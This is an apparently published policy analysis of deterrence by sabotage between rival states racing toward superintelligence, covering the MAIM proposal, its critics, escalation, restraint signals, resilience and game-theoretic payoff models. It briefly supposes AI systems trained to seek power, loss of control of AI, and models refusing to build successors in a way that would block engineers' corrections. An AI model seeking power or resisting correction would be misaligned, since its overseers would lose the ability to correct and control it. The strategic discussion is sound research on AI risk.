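The rival may misread the exercise itself. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert of American forces. A later US government review judged that this was the right decision, but that the officers had made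 it on instinct, without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

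## Can threats of sabotage deter a project that rivals cannot see?

Threats of sabotage might slow or discourage an AI project that runs openly in a few large data centres. They are much weaker against a hidden project, because a government has little to fear from a rival that doesn't know where the project is or even that it exists.

The best-known plan for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

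### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government that learns a rival is building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, every country is in danger, including the government's own. If the rival keeps control, it may gain the power to dominate other countries. Either way, the government has a reason to disable the project before the rival finishes it. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason not to begin.

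Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible, because frontier AI needs data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could protect itself against these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather put into research.

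The threat covers only some AI work, mainly what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help and designs its own successors. They expect rivals to respond in steps.

1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which spoils the work without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supports them.
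4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. A state escalates only as far as it must, and its rival can back down at any step.

To keep escalation from ending in war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain to each other in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They also want inspections and other checks, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. Their most unusual advice is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences severely, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation.

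Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts first, before its rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, it would be prevention, because the rival need not be about to attack.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, classes most steps on the ladder as deterrence by denial. A state is deterred by denial when it expects its plan to fail, and by punishment when it expects to end up worse off even if the plan succeeds. Only the top step, wider hostilities, would add punishment.

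This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Two of these are that a victim knows who attacked it and that its weapons survive to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply correctly that MAIM needs neither, because a developer who expects the project to fail has less reason to invest in it, whoever causes the failure. But they also want to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning because the victim may not know who objected or to what, and may even mistake the sabotage for an ordinary failure.

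### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney criticize Hendrycks and colleagues for conflating the claim that states will behave in this way with the claim that they should. A defender of MAIM, in a comment under their critique, accepts that the paper could have been clearer. The two claims need different evidence, because states might well sabotage each other's AI projects and make the world more dangerous by doing so.

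In an article for IAPS, Oscar Delaney has since estimated the probability of each step in the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

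Delaney describes his 25% result as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but his own definitions imply a higher figure. His second estimate already includes the delay, so the chance of a delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and America then gives way. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but the 17-point difference illustrates how sabotage could happen without producing the settlement that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

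One of Delaney's reasons for doubt is that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this scepticism might not see the danger in time to attack.

Whether anyone should encourage MAIM depends partly on values. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that began with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown under the threat of sabotage, and an American race that nobody interrupts. Someone who thinks researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some attacks to get one, but someone who mainly fears a nuclear winter would not. A supporter of MAIM would build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could monitor them, while an opponent would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

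A slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also lead them to build more dangerous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that states locked in mutual deterrence would want AI systems able to prevail over a powerful enemy. Designers would then have a reason to make those systems seek power, the trait safety researchers most want to avoid. States would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so the additional danger is hard to estimate.

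### What an attacker would have to know

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. Seeing enough means knowing four things, each of which is harder to learn when a project is secret, scattered or driven mainly by better algorithms.

| What the attacker must know | Secret project | Project spread over many sites | Progress driven by algorithms |
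|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Needs an inside source | Each site may look like ordinary business | No new buildings or chip orders to notice |
| Where it runs | Needs an inside source or a lucky search | Must find most of the sites | Methods are in people's heads and in files that are easy to copy |
| How close it is to the forbidden point | Depends on internal test results | No single site shows the total | One discovery could bring it months closer |
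| Whether sabotage worked | The victim can hide its recovery | Work may have moved elsewhere | The victim keeps what it has learned |

To deter a project by threatening sabotage, rivals must know that it exists. This is hard because a company could start an intelligence recursion, which MAIM forbids, in a data centre that everyone already knows about. Rivals would also have many places to watch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, with several more in allied European countries.

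**Where the project runs** is the easiest of the four to discover today, because the largest AI projects need enormous sites. It would become harder if developers learned to train models across many smaller data centres. An attacker that found and sabotaged six of ten sites might only slow the project, and the owner would then guard the rest more closely.

Rivals would probably find it hardest to establish how close the project is to the forbidden point. METR could not determine Anthropic's pace multiplier precisely, even with the company's help. MIRI points out that developers can't predict exactly how good their next model will be at a given task, and a model can improve a good deal after its main training. A foreign government would be trying to learn something that the laboratory itself might not know.

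Writers on MAIM pay less attention to how an attacker would learn whether sabotage had worked. As in Iran, the attacker may lose the sources it needs, since the victim will look for leaks, change its routines and move its best people. A laboratory would also have reason to exaggerate the damage, to avoid a second attack while it rebuilt. The attacker would then have to decide whether to attack again without knowing if the project had survived.

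Suppose a state has an 80% chance of getting each of the four right. If the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of getting all four right (0.8⁴). In practice they are not independent, because a spy in the right job could supply all four answers, and the state might lose all four if the laboratory caught that spy.

A simple calculation gives an idea of whether 41% would be enough. Compared with holding back, let G be what a state gains by reaching superintelligence first, and L what it loses if rivals stop it. If s is the chance that they stop it, racing pays on average when

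(1 − s)G > sL,

which means whenever s is below G/(G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, rivals need a 90% chance of stopping the project in order to deter it. If they have only a 41% chance, they must be able to inflict a loss about 1.4 times as large as the gain.

Disrupting an AI project can hardly hurt its owner more than world dominance would benefit it. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that sabotage alone is too weak a threat and states would have to threaten wider punishment, at a much higher risk of war. It also allows that cautious leaders may give up a gamble that looks good on average, which would help deterrence by Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). However, leaders who expect the rival to race will think that holding back is dangerous too. They then have more to gain from racing, so the threat has to be stronger to deter them.

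### The objection from poor visibility

A state that can't see a rival's project clearly may sabotage a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. An AI Frontiers essay, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, but Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the second, American spies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. The essay argues that MAIM relies too heavily on evidence about hardware, which doesn't reveal better algorithms.

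Better spying would help, but a spy who can find out how far a laboratory has got can usually steal its methods too. The laboratory's government therefore can't tell whether the spy came to check on the project or to copy it. During the Cold War both superpowers tolerated some spying, but they might not have if the same spies could have carried home a complete working weapon.

The threat of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to hide its progress. AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI seem less advanced than it is, and an American laboratory could have the same motive. Even an honest developer would have a new reason to keep quiet about good results. So a government that announces a policy of sabotage may end up with worse information than it had before.

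Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that rivals would spy on each other and worry in any case, but this doesn't answer most of the objection, because some policies need much more information than others. A government can respond to uncertainty by protecting its submarines and power grid without knowing much about the rival's laboratories, but it has to know a great deal about them if it plans to disable a project shortly before success.

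Hendrycks and colleagues also answer that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival crosses the line, and it can't tell without the inspections the threat is supposed to obtain.

Threats of sabotage might still deter hidden projects that need a lot of hardware. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten any attempt to build a large underground data centre. An observer has a fair chance of noticing the excavation, and doesn't need to know what the chips will do. But a state that threatened every hidden building would threaten some that had nothing to do with superintelligence, and its rival would have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail. A rule about buildings also wouldn't help with a discovery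 made by a few engineers in a publicly known laboratory.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state that hardens its project and refuses inspections would confirm its hostile intentions. This is the weakest part of their reply, because even a peaceful state has good reason to protect its data centres once rivals have threatened sabotage.

### The objection from unclear red lines

A red line is a limit that triggers a response if a rival crosses it. Three of MIRI's seven conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line: a rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. MIRI doubts that an intelligence recursion meets these conditions. By the time a fleet of AI researchers is at work, the project may be so far along that others have almost no time to react.

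Developers will probably also approach a rival's red line gradually, in steps too small to justify a fight, which strategists call salami slicing. AI's share of the research at Anthropic has been rising for months, and a rival that intended to act when the work became fully autonomous would have to decide whether that meant 90%, 99% or 100%. Many of the steps also have innocent purposes. For example, a laboratory that trains a better programming model for its customers will usually end up with a better AI researcher.

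Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require reasonable behavior also influence conduct, although no statute spells out everything "reasonable" covers. Delaney's IAPS article gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

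These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in each of them the victim would know that something had happened. A blackout is obvious, and radar can usually detect an aircraft, so the uncertainty is about how the victim will respond. When AI research is hidden, other states may also be unsure whether anything has happened, and a rival that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to worry about how they would respond.

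Sources also disagree about how much time rivals would have to act. AI Frontiers warns of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, and MIRI also thinks a recursion could be too fast to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The evidence so far favours their view, since the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated would take well over a year. But a careful government might spend much of that time confirming that a rival's recursion was under way.

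Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a different problem in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. In the formula above, L is then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja works better here. They want to tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods such as recursion. A state that gave up those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that carried on would risk an attack on its data centres, in which it might lose both.

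But a narrow red line is hard to observe from outside. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which foreign governments can monitor far more easily. States would find this line much harder to respect, because they would have to give up many of the ordinary benefits of advanced AI. So Hendrycks and Khoja can answer Rehman and colleagues with a narrow line or MIRI with a broad one, but they can't answer both with the same line.

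### The objection that sabotage wears off

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild data centres and move training to other sites. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from the last good copy of the model. MIRI's author has watched two tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but the author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. A few games can't establish what would really happen, but their result fits the history of attacks on nuclear programmes, which mostly caused delays.

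The amount of sabotage needed to hold back a fast laboratory depends on its pace multiplier, m. If attacks keep the laboratory idle for a fraction x of the time, its average pace is m(1 − x). Its lead over a rival working at the old pace stops growing only when x reaches 1 − 1/m. The rival would therefore have to keep the laboratory idle half the time at a multiplier of 2, two-thirds of the time at 3, and 90% of the time at 10. If the victim retaliates by keeping the attacker's laboratories idle half the time, the idle time required at a multiplier of 3 rises from two-thirds to 83%.

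Some effects might last longer. Delaney suggests in his IAPS article that China could tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to rely on them, and a state can't turn AI into military power if its armed forces don't trust it. An owner could try to settle the doubt by training a clean model from scratch, but that would also take time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks on large data centres do little to stop engineers from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. As algorithms and chips improve, a developer needs less equipment to reach the same result, and eventually will not need large data centres to go beyond today's frontier. If efficiency keeps rising about sixfold a year, the rate that Chan and colleagues use, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 17,000 in a year and fewer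 than 3,000 in two years. Running a large number of automated researchers and their experiments would still take many chips, so a recursion might remain visible for longer than the training of a single model.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can check on each other by agreement. They also think MAIM would be useful against a rival that raced anyway, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might turn to safer methods less likely to provoke an attack.

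This argument shows that sabotage could delay a project, and even a few months could be valuable if governments used them to negotiate. But Hendrycks and Khoja also conclude that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response. That doesn't follow from the ability to cause delays, particularly if the state thinks it can hide, rebuild and still finish first.

### The objection from escalation

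Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently preparing to strike first, on evidence that might be wrong. He adds that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

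Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Mazarr about how many targets a saboteur would have to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a few very large data centres, which a state might disable by cyberattack. Mazarr is thinking of the whole system of companies, sites and suppliers that could carry on the work. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about a project in a few known places, but Mazarr's picture is more realistic when the research is spread out or hidden.

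A state threatened with sabotage could also deter it by threatening retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague red lines work. But if the threat does deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

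Better defences against sabotage could make the situation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because AI systems will find and repair flaws in their software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states would lose the intermediate steps of escalation and have only missiles left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model at a particular site could then start a nuclear crisis by firing missiles at that site.

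They also point out that every important decision maker would need to believe in MAIM for it to work. During the Cold War, some officers missed orders or misread situations at the worst moment. An American president who had never taken superintelligence seriously might see an attack on a data centre as plain aggression, while Beijing thought it had given ample warning.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone else. They expect governments to accept this view as they grasp the stakes, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Ideas about legitimate force can change, but the argument also assumes that a state can recognise a bid for dominance, which can look much like ordinary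 commercial research.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that superintelligence would create anyway. States that fear for their survival may turn to sabotage whether or not anyone proposes a theory of it, and some agreed steps would then be better than none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. The reply is a good argument for discussing limits on sabotage before a crisis, but it doesn't show that governments should announce that they are ready to commit sabotage.

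### Games in which sabotage is the best move

Philip Root published RAND's models of the AI race in June 2026. In the simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma, the two players end up sabotaging each other. Each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did.

This counts more against MAIM than for it. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to be conditional, so that a state which holds back can expect its rivals to leave it alone. In Root's simplest game, each country gains by sabotaging the other even if the other cooperates, so holding back does not protect a country from sabotage. His model supports the forecast that states will sabotage each other, but gives no reason to think that this would lead them to show restraint.

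Shared danger might change the result. When Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems or a loss of control, cooperation against the spread of AI can become possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use two sets of payoffs to show how such a change works when players choose between racing and holding back. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

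| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | With the risks of racing and the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). With the other payoffs, it does better by holding back if its rival does (5 instead of 3) and by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and that both players will choose the better one if each is confident that the other will. It also describes mutual assured destruction as a stag hunt, provided that both sides can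 retaliate after an attack.

If the numbers in the last column were exact, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than one-third likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the outcomes would still rank in the same order, but the country would need to be more than two-thirds sure. Hidden acceleration makes that confidence harder to reach, because a country can't see whether its rival is holding back.

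Conditional sabotage can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a country that holds back has a chance s of stopping a lone racer. If it succeeds, the racer gets 0 and the other country gets 3, as if both had held back. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − s), which is less than 3 once s is above 25%. Above 67%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. At the 41% from the earlier example, which is between these thresholds, each country should hold back only if it is at least 55% sure that the other will.

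These thresholds are much lower than the 90% in the earlier calculation because winning is worth only slightly more here than mutual restraint (4 against 3). If winning were worth 30, the chance of stopping a lone racer would again have to exceed 90% for holding back to make sense. MAIM is therefore least likely to deter a government that believes superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, even though it is mainly meant to deter such governments.

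## Can restraint or resilience reduce the pressure to attack?

Resilience can probably reduce the pressure, because a state can prepare to absorb an attack without having to convince its rival of anything. Restraint is harder because a state has to persuade its rival that it would never exploit an overwhelming lead, and such promises are least believable when the lead looks largest. Such promises may still help with a rival that is unsure whether the lead is coming.

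### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways to avert a preventive attack into three. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, so that a rival would expect to lose too much by attacking. Or it can reassure the rival, so that leaving the projects alone looks tolerable.

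Protection includes air defences, secret locations, stronger cybersecurity and spare sites. The state pays for most of it in advance, and an AI project has many weak points, from its power supply to its staff. Mueller adds that protection deters attacks only if attacking has some downside for the attacker. A hacker who can keep trying with almost no downside may do so even when each attempt is nearly hopeless. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of fifty works is 64%.

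Threats of retaliation can also fail to deter an attack. A state losing the AI race might accept losing its own laboratories if it could destroy the leader's first, so the leader has to threaten something worse than an equal response. But a rival may not believe that anyone would start a war over a small act of sabotage, particularly one it expects to deny.

Reassurance is meant to change what a rival expects to happen if it does nothing. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because peace on the available terms looked so bad to them. Mueller can imagine Beijing feeling the same way if it were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. He suggests possible remedies ranging from joint AI development to openness about American aims.

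Most states would combine the three approaches, but some of the measures work against each other.

| Measure | How it could prevent an attack | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding data centres | The attacker can't find them | It looks like a secret bid for dominance |
| Hardening them | The attack would probably fail | The rival loses its means of stopping a dangerous project |
| Leaving them exposed | The rival can afford to wait, since it could still attack later | A rival that doesn't want to wait has an easy target |
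| Building them near cities | Retaliation for so many deaths would be more believable | Many civilians die if the threat fails |
| Sharing AI technology | The rival is less suspicious and has less to lose | The rival may use it to build better weapons |
| Keeping spare sites and backups | The attack would achieve little | It costs money, but threatens nobody |
| Getting better at tracing attacks | The attacker can't count on staying anonymous | No obvious drawback |

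When research is accelerating, the most serious conflict is between hiding data centres and leaving them exposed. A rival that already suspects a hidden speedup will take newly hidden data centres as confirmation. Exposed data centres reassure a rival only while it believes it will still be able to attack next year. If it expects to lose that chance, it has a reason to attack them now. The United States would also find it difficult to leave its data centres exposed deliberately, because its AI industry is large and privately owned, with many duplicate facilities.

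Mueller therefore favours the measures in the last two rows, which interfere least with the others. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because AI companies influence public expectations of AGI more than governments do, and bold predictions help the companies attract investors.

### Promising not to overwhelm a rival

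Patell and Guest examine the hardest form of reassurance. By restraint they mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call using that power "trampling". Restraint doesn't require the United States to slow its research or give up its lead. It is meant to prevent a preventive war against the United States. At times during the Cold War, Washington set a precedent by designing its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

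Any state can promise restraint, so a promise needs evidence to support it. A costly signal is an action that makes a message more believable because of its cost to the sender. Patell and Guest use four kinds, which differ in when the state bears that cost.

- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its promise. A public pledge works this way, because breaking it would damage the state's reputation.
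- **Sunk costs:** the state pays at once, whatever it does later. Building a military base in an ally's country is an example.
- **Instalment costs:** the state pays later, again whatever it does. The upkeep of that base is an example.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays at once but recovers the money if it behaves as promised, as with a deposit.

A simplified version of their model shows why these signals can fail. Suppose State A will soon be able to trample State B. If they fought now, each side would lose 20. If A trampled B later, B would lose 100, an aggressive A would gain 60, and a restrained A would gain nothing. A publicly promises restraint and would lose 40 in reputation if it broke the promise.

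An aggressive A would still gain a net 20 by breaking its promise. The penalty applies only if A breaks the promise, so an aggressive A would make it as readily as a restrained A, and B learns nothing from hearing it. If B thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A is aggressive, it expects to lose more than 20 by waiting and does better to attack. The promise would restrain an aggressive A only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 60.

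A can't prove its good faith by paying in advance. A restrained A would pay up to 20, because it would lose that much in the war it avoids. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and gain 60 afterwards. Any payment large enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one. Instalments fail for the same reason, so penalties and deposits are more promising signals.

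Even these face two problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a promise made now may not bind a state that later becomes much stronger. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Damage to a state's reputation matters because other countries can punish it in future dealings, but a state that dominated them all would have less to fear from such punishment. This is an extreme form of the general commitment problem, because the gain from breaking the promise could be almost unlimited.

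The second is the type shift problem: a state's aims may change. A new president may want different things, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. In the example, suppose that A would lose 60 by breaking the promise, which is enough to restrain its present government. A later government might value dominance at 90 and break the promise anyway. If B puts the chance of that above 20%, B should attack, even if it is sure that A's present leaders are sincere.

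### Taking the option away

A state could avoid both problems by making trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to trample a rival, or systems that have them but would refuse to use them that way.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users regularly get AI models to do things their developers have forbidden. A model that refused to design weapons could still help with science that later made weapons possible, as in OpenAI's scenario of rapid advances in undersea sensing. And because AI systems help to build their successors, each one would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Such refusals would be dangerous too, because engineers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

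The rival would also have to be sure that the guarantee covered every powerful American system, because a single secret project would make the guarantee worthless.

Patell and Guest also explore some stranger ideas. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and its original target at the same time. Another idea is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. This would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up much of the American arsenal and nobody could make them falsely detect an attack. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

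More ordinary steps are available. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter. A 2014 bill would have covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Some signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret AI weapons, Beijing might reasonably conclude that such weapons were coming.

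### Why a rival's doubts help

So far we have assumed B knows that A will soon be able to trample it. Real governments would be much less sure. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample its adversaries.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that A will get it. The chance that A will get it is then 25%. With the same costs as before, B should attack only if it is more than 80% sure that A would use the advantage, compared with 20% when A was certain to have one. A rival with these doubts could be deeply suspicious of American intentions and still prefer to wait, so even a weak signal of restraint might be enough. If B expects to catch up within a few years, it may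 need to trust A only until then.

This is the most useful part of the argument for restraint, but it depends on the rival remaining doubtful about the technology. If reports of an intelligence explosion made B 90% sure of each of the first two points, the threshold would fall from 80% to about 25%. Hidden acceleration could therefore undo the effect of a weak signal just as a crisis began. States would do better to send such signals early, while their rivals still have doubts.

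### Getting ready for whatever comes

Resilience depends less than restraint on the rival's trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the move to AGI, whatever course that takes. The name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a state "rides out" an attack by absorbing it and remaining able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces. They don't present this as a plan to win the AGI race or slow it down.

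Resilience is attractive because, unlike sabotage, it doesn't depend on knowing the rival's pace. Backup power and protected communications are useful whether that pace multiplier is 1.3 or 3, though a faster rival leaves less time to prepare. Resilience also reduces the harm a state would suffer by falling behind, which is one of the main motives for a preventive attack.

However, other states may find it hard to tell resilience from rearmament. A system that finds weaknesses in an adversary's new weapons could help a state defend against them or attack first. Spare data centres and hospital generators are much less ambiguous.

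Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines restraint with resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The main part of the plan is resilience across society, including critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training.

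He compares this resilience to second-strike capability, because he wants any state tempted to use superintelligence against another to expect that its victim could still respond. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he treats the promises as a starting point.

Parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but his protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI facilities. If both countries did that, each would know less about the other. Spare capacity at known sites would give much of the same protection without the secrecy. The aim of never falling decisively behind can also lead to a race, because a government that can't see its rival's best models may overinvest to be safe, and its rival may then do the same.

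The plan also depends on progress being gradual, as he expects. If he is right, each side will have time to adapt to the other's advances. If a gap opened within a few months, the intelligence reports might come too late and the promises would be hardest to keep. The physical preparations would keep some of their value in either case, so they are the safest part of the plan to start with.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

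Some writers want states to stay out of the race to superintelligence altogether. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

The first danger is a preventive attack. A rival might hold back if it thought it could steal the research, but then America would lose its lead. Better security would make an attack more likely by preventing the theft. The rival might also hold back if it expected to win the race, but the race would have to be very close, and America would then have no lead to use for safety work.

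The second danger is losing control of the system. Only very fast progress is likely to bring a decisive advantage, because gradual progress would give rivals time to copy it or interfere. But fast progress also leaves the least time to make a system safe, and the stronger the system is, the worse the disaster if nobody can control it.

The third danger is that a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own if it won. A few people in a company or the government would control a system that could overpower foreign armies, and that system could also overpower domestic opponents.

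These arguments are strongest against someone who fully accepts both assumptions. A government that expected a useful lead but no decisive advantage could race with much less fear of any of the three dangers, and it would also have less reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their description of the game implies that it should go to the racer. With that correction, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is so low because they value winning alone at only a fifth of mutual restraint, which someone who wants to race would dispute.

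Rendall and colleagues add that America might lose the race. They also reject the idea that a comfortable lead would give Washington time to make its AI safe, because China might attack before America could use the lead, and the American government might not choose to use it for safety. Since they doubt that China is racing yet, they fear that by racing, America could create the rival it is worried about. Critics of a pause can point to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. One company's plans don't prove what Beijing intends, but they make the American fear easier to understand.

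### When would a pause be in a state's own interest?

A pause might be better for everyone and still fail if each state gained by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when this would happen, using two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. The result depends largely on how bad that harm would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which the model sets at 1.

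If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three ranges for the harm from losing control.

- Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

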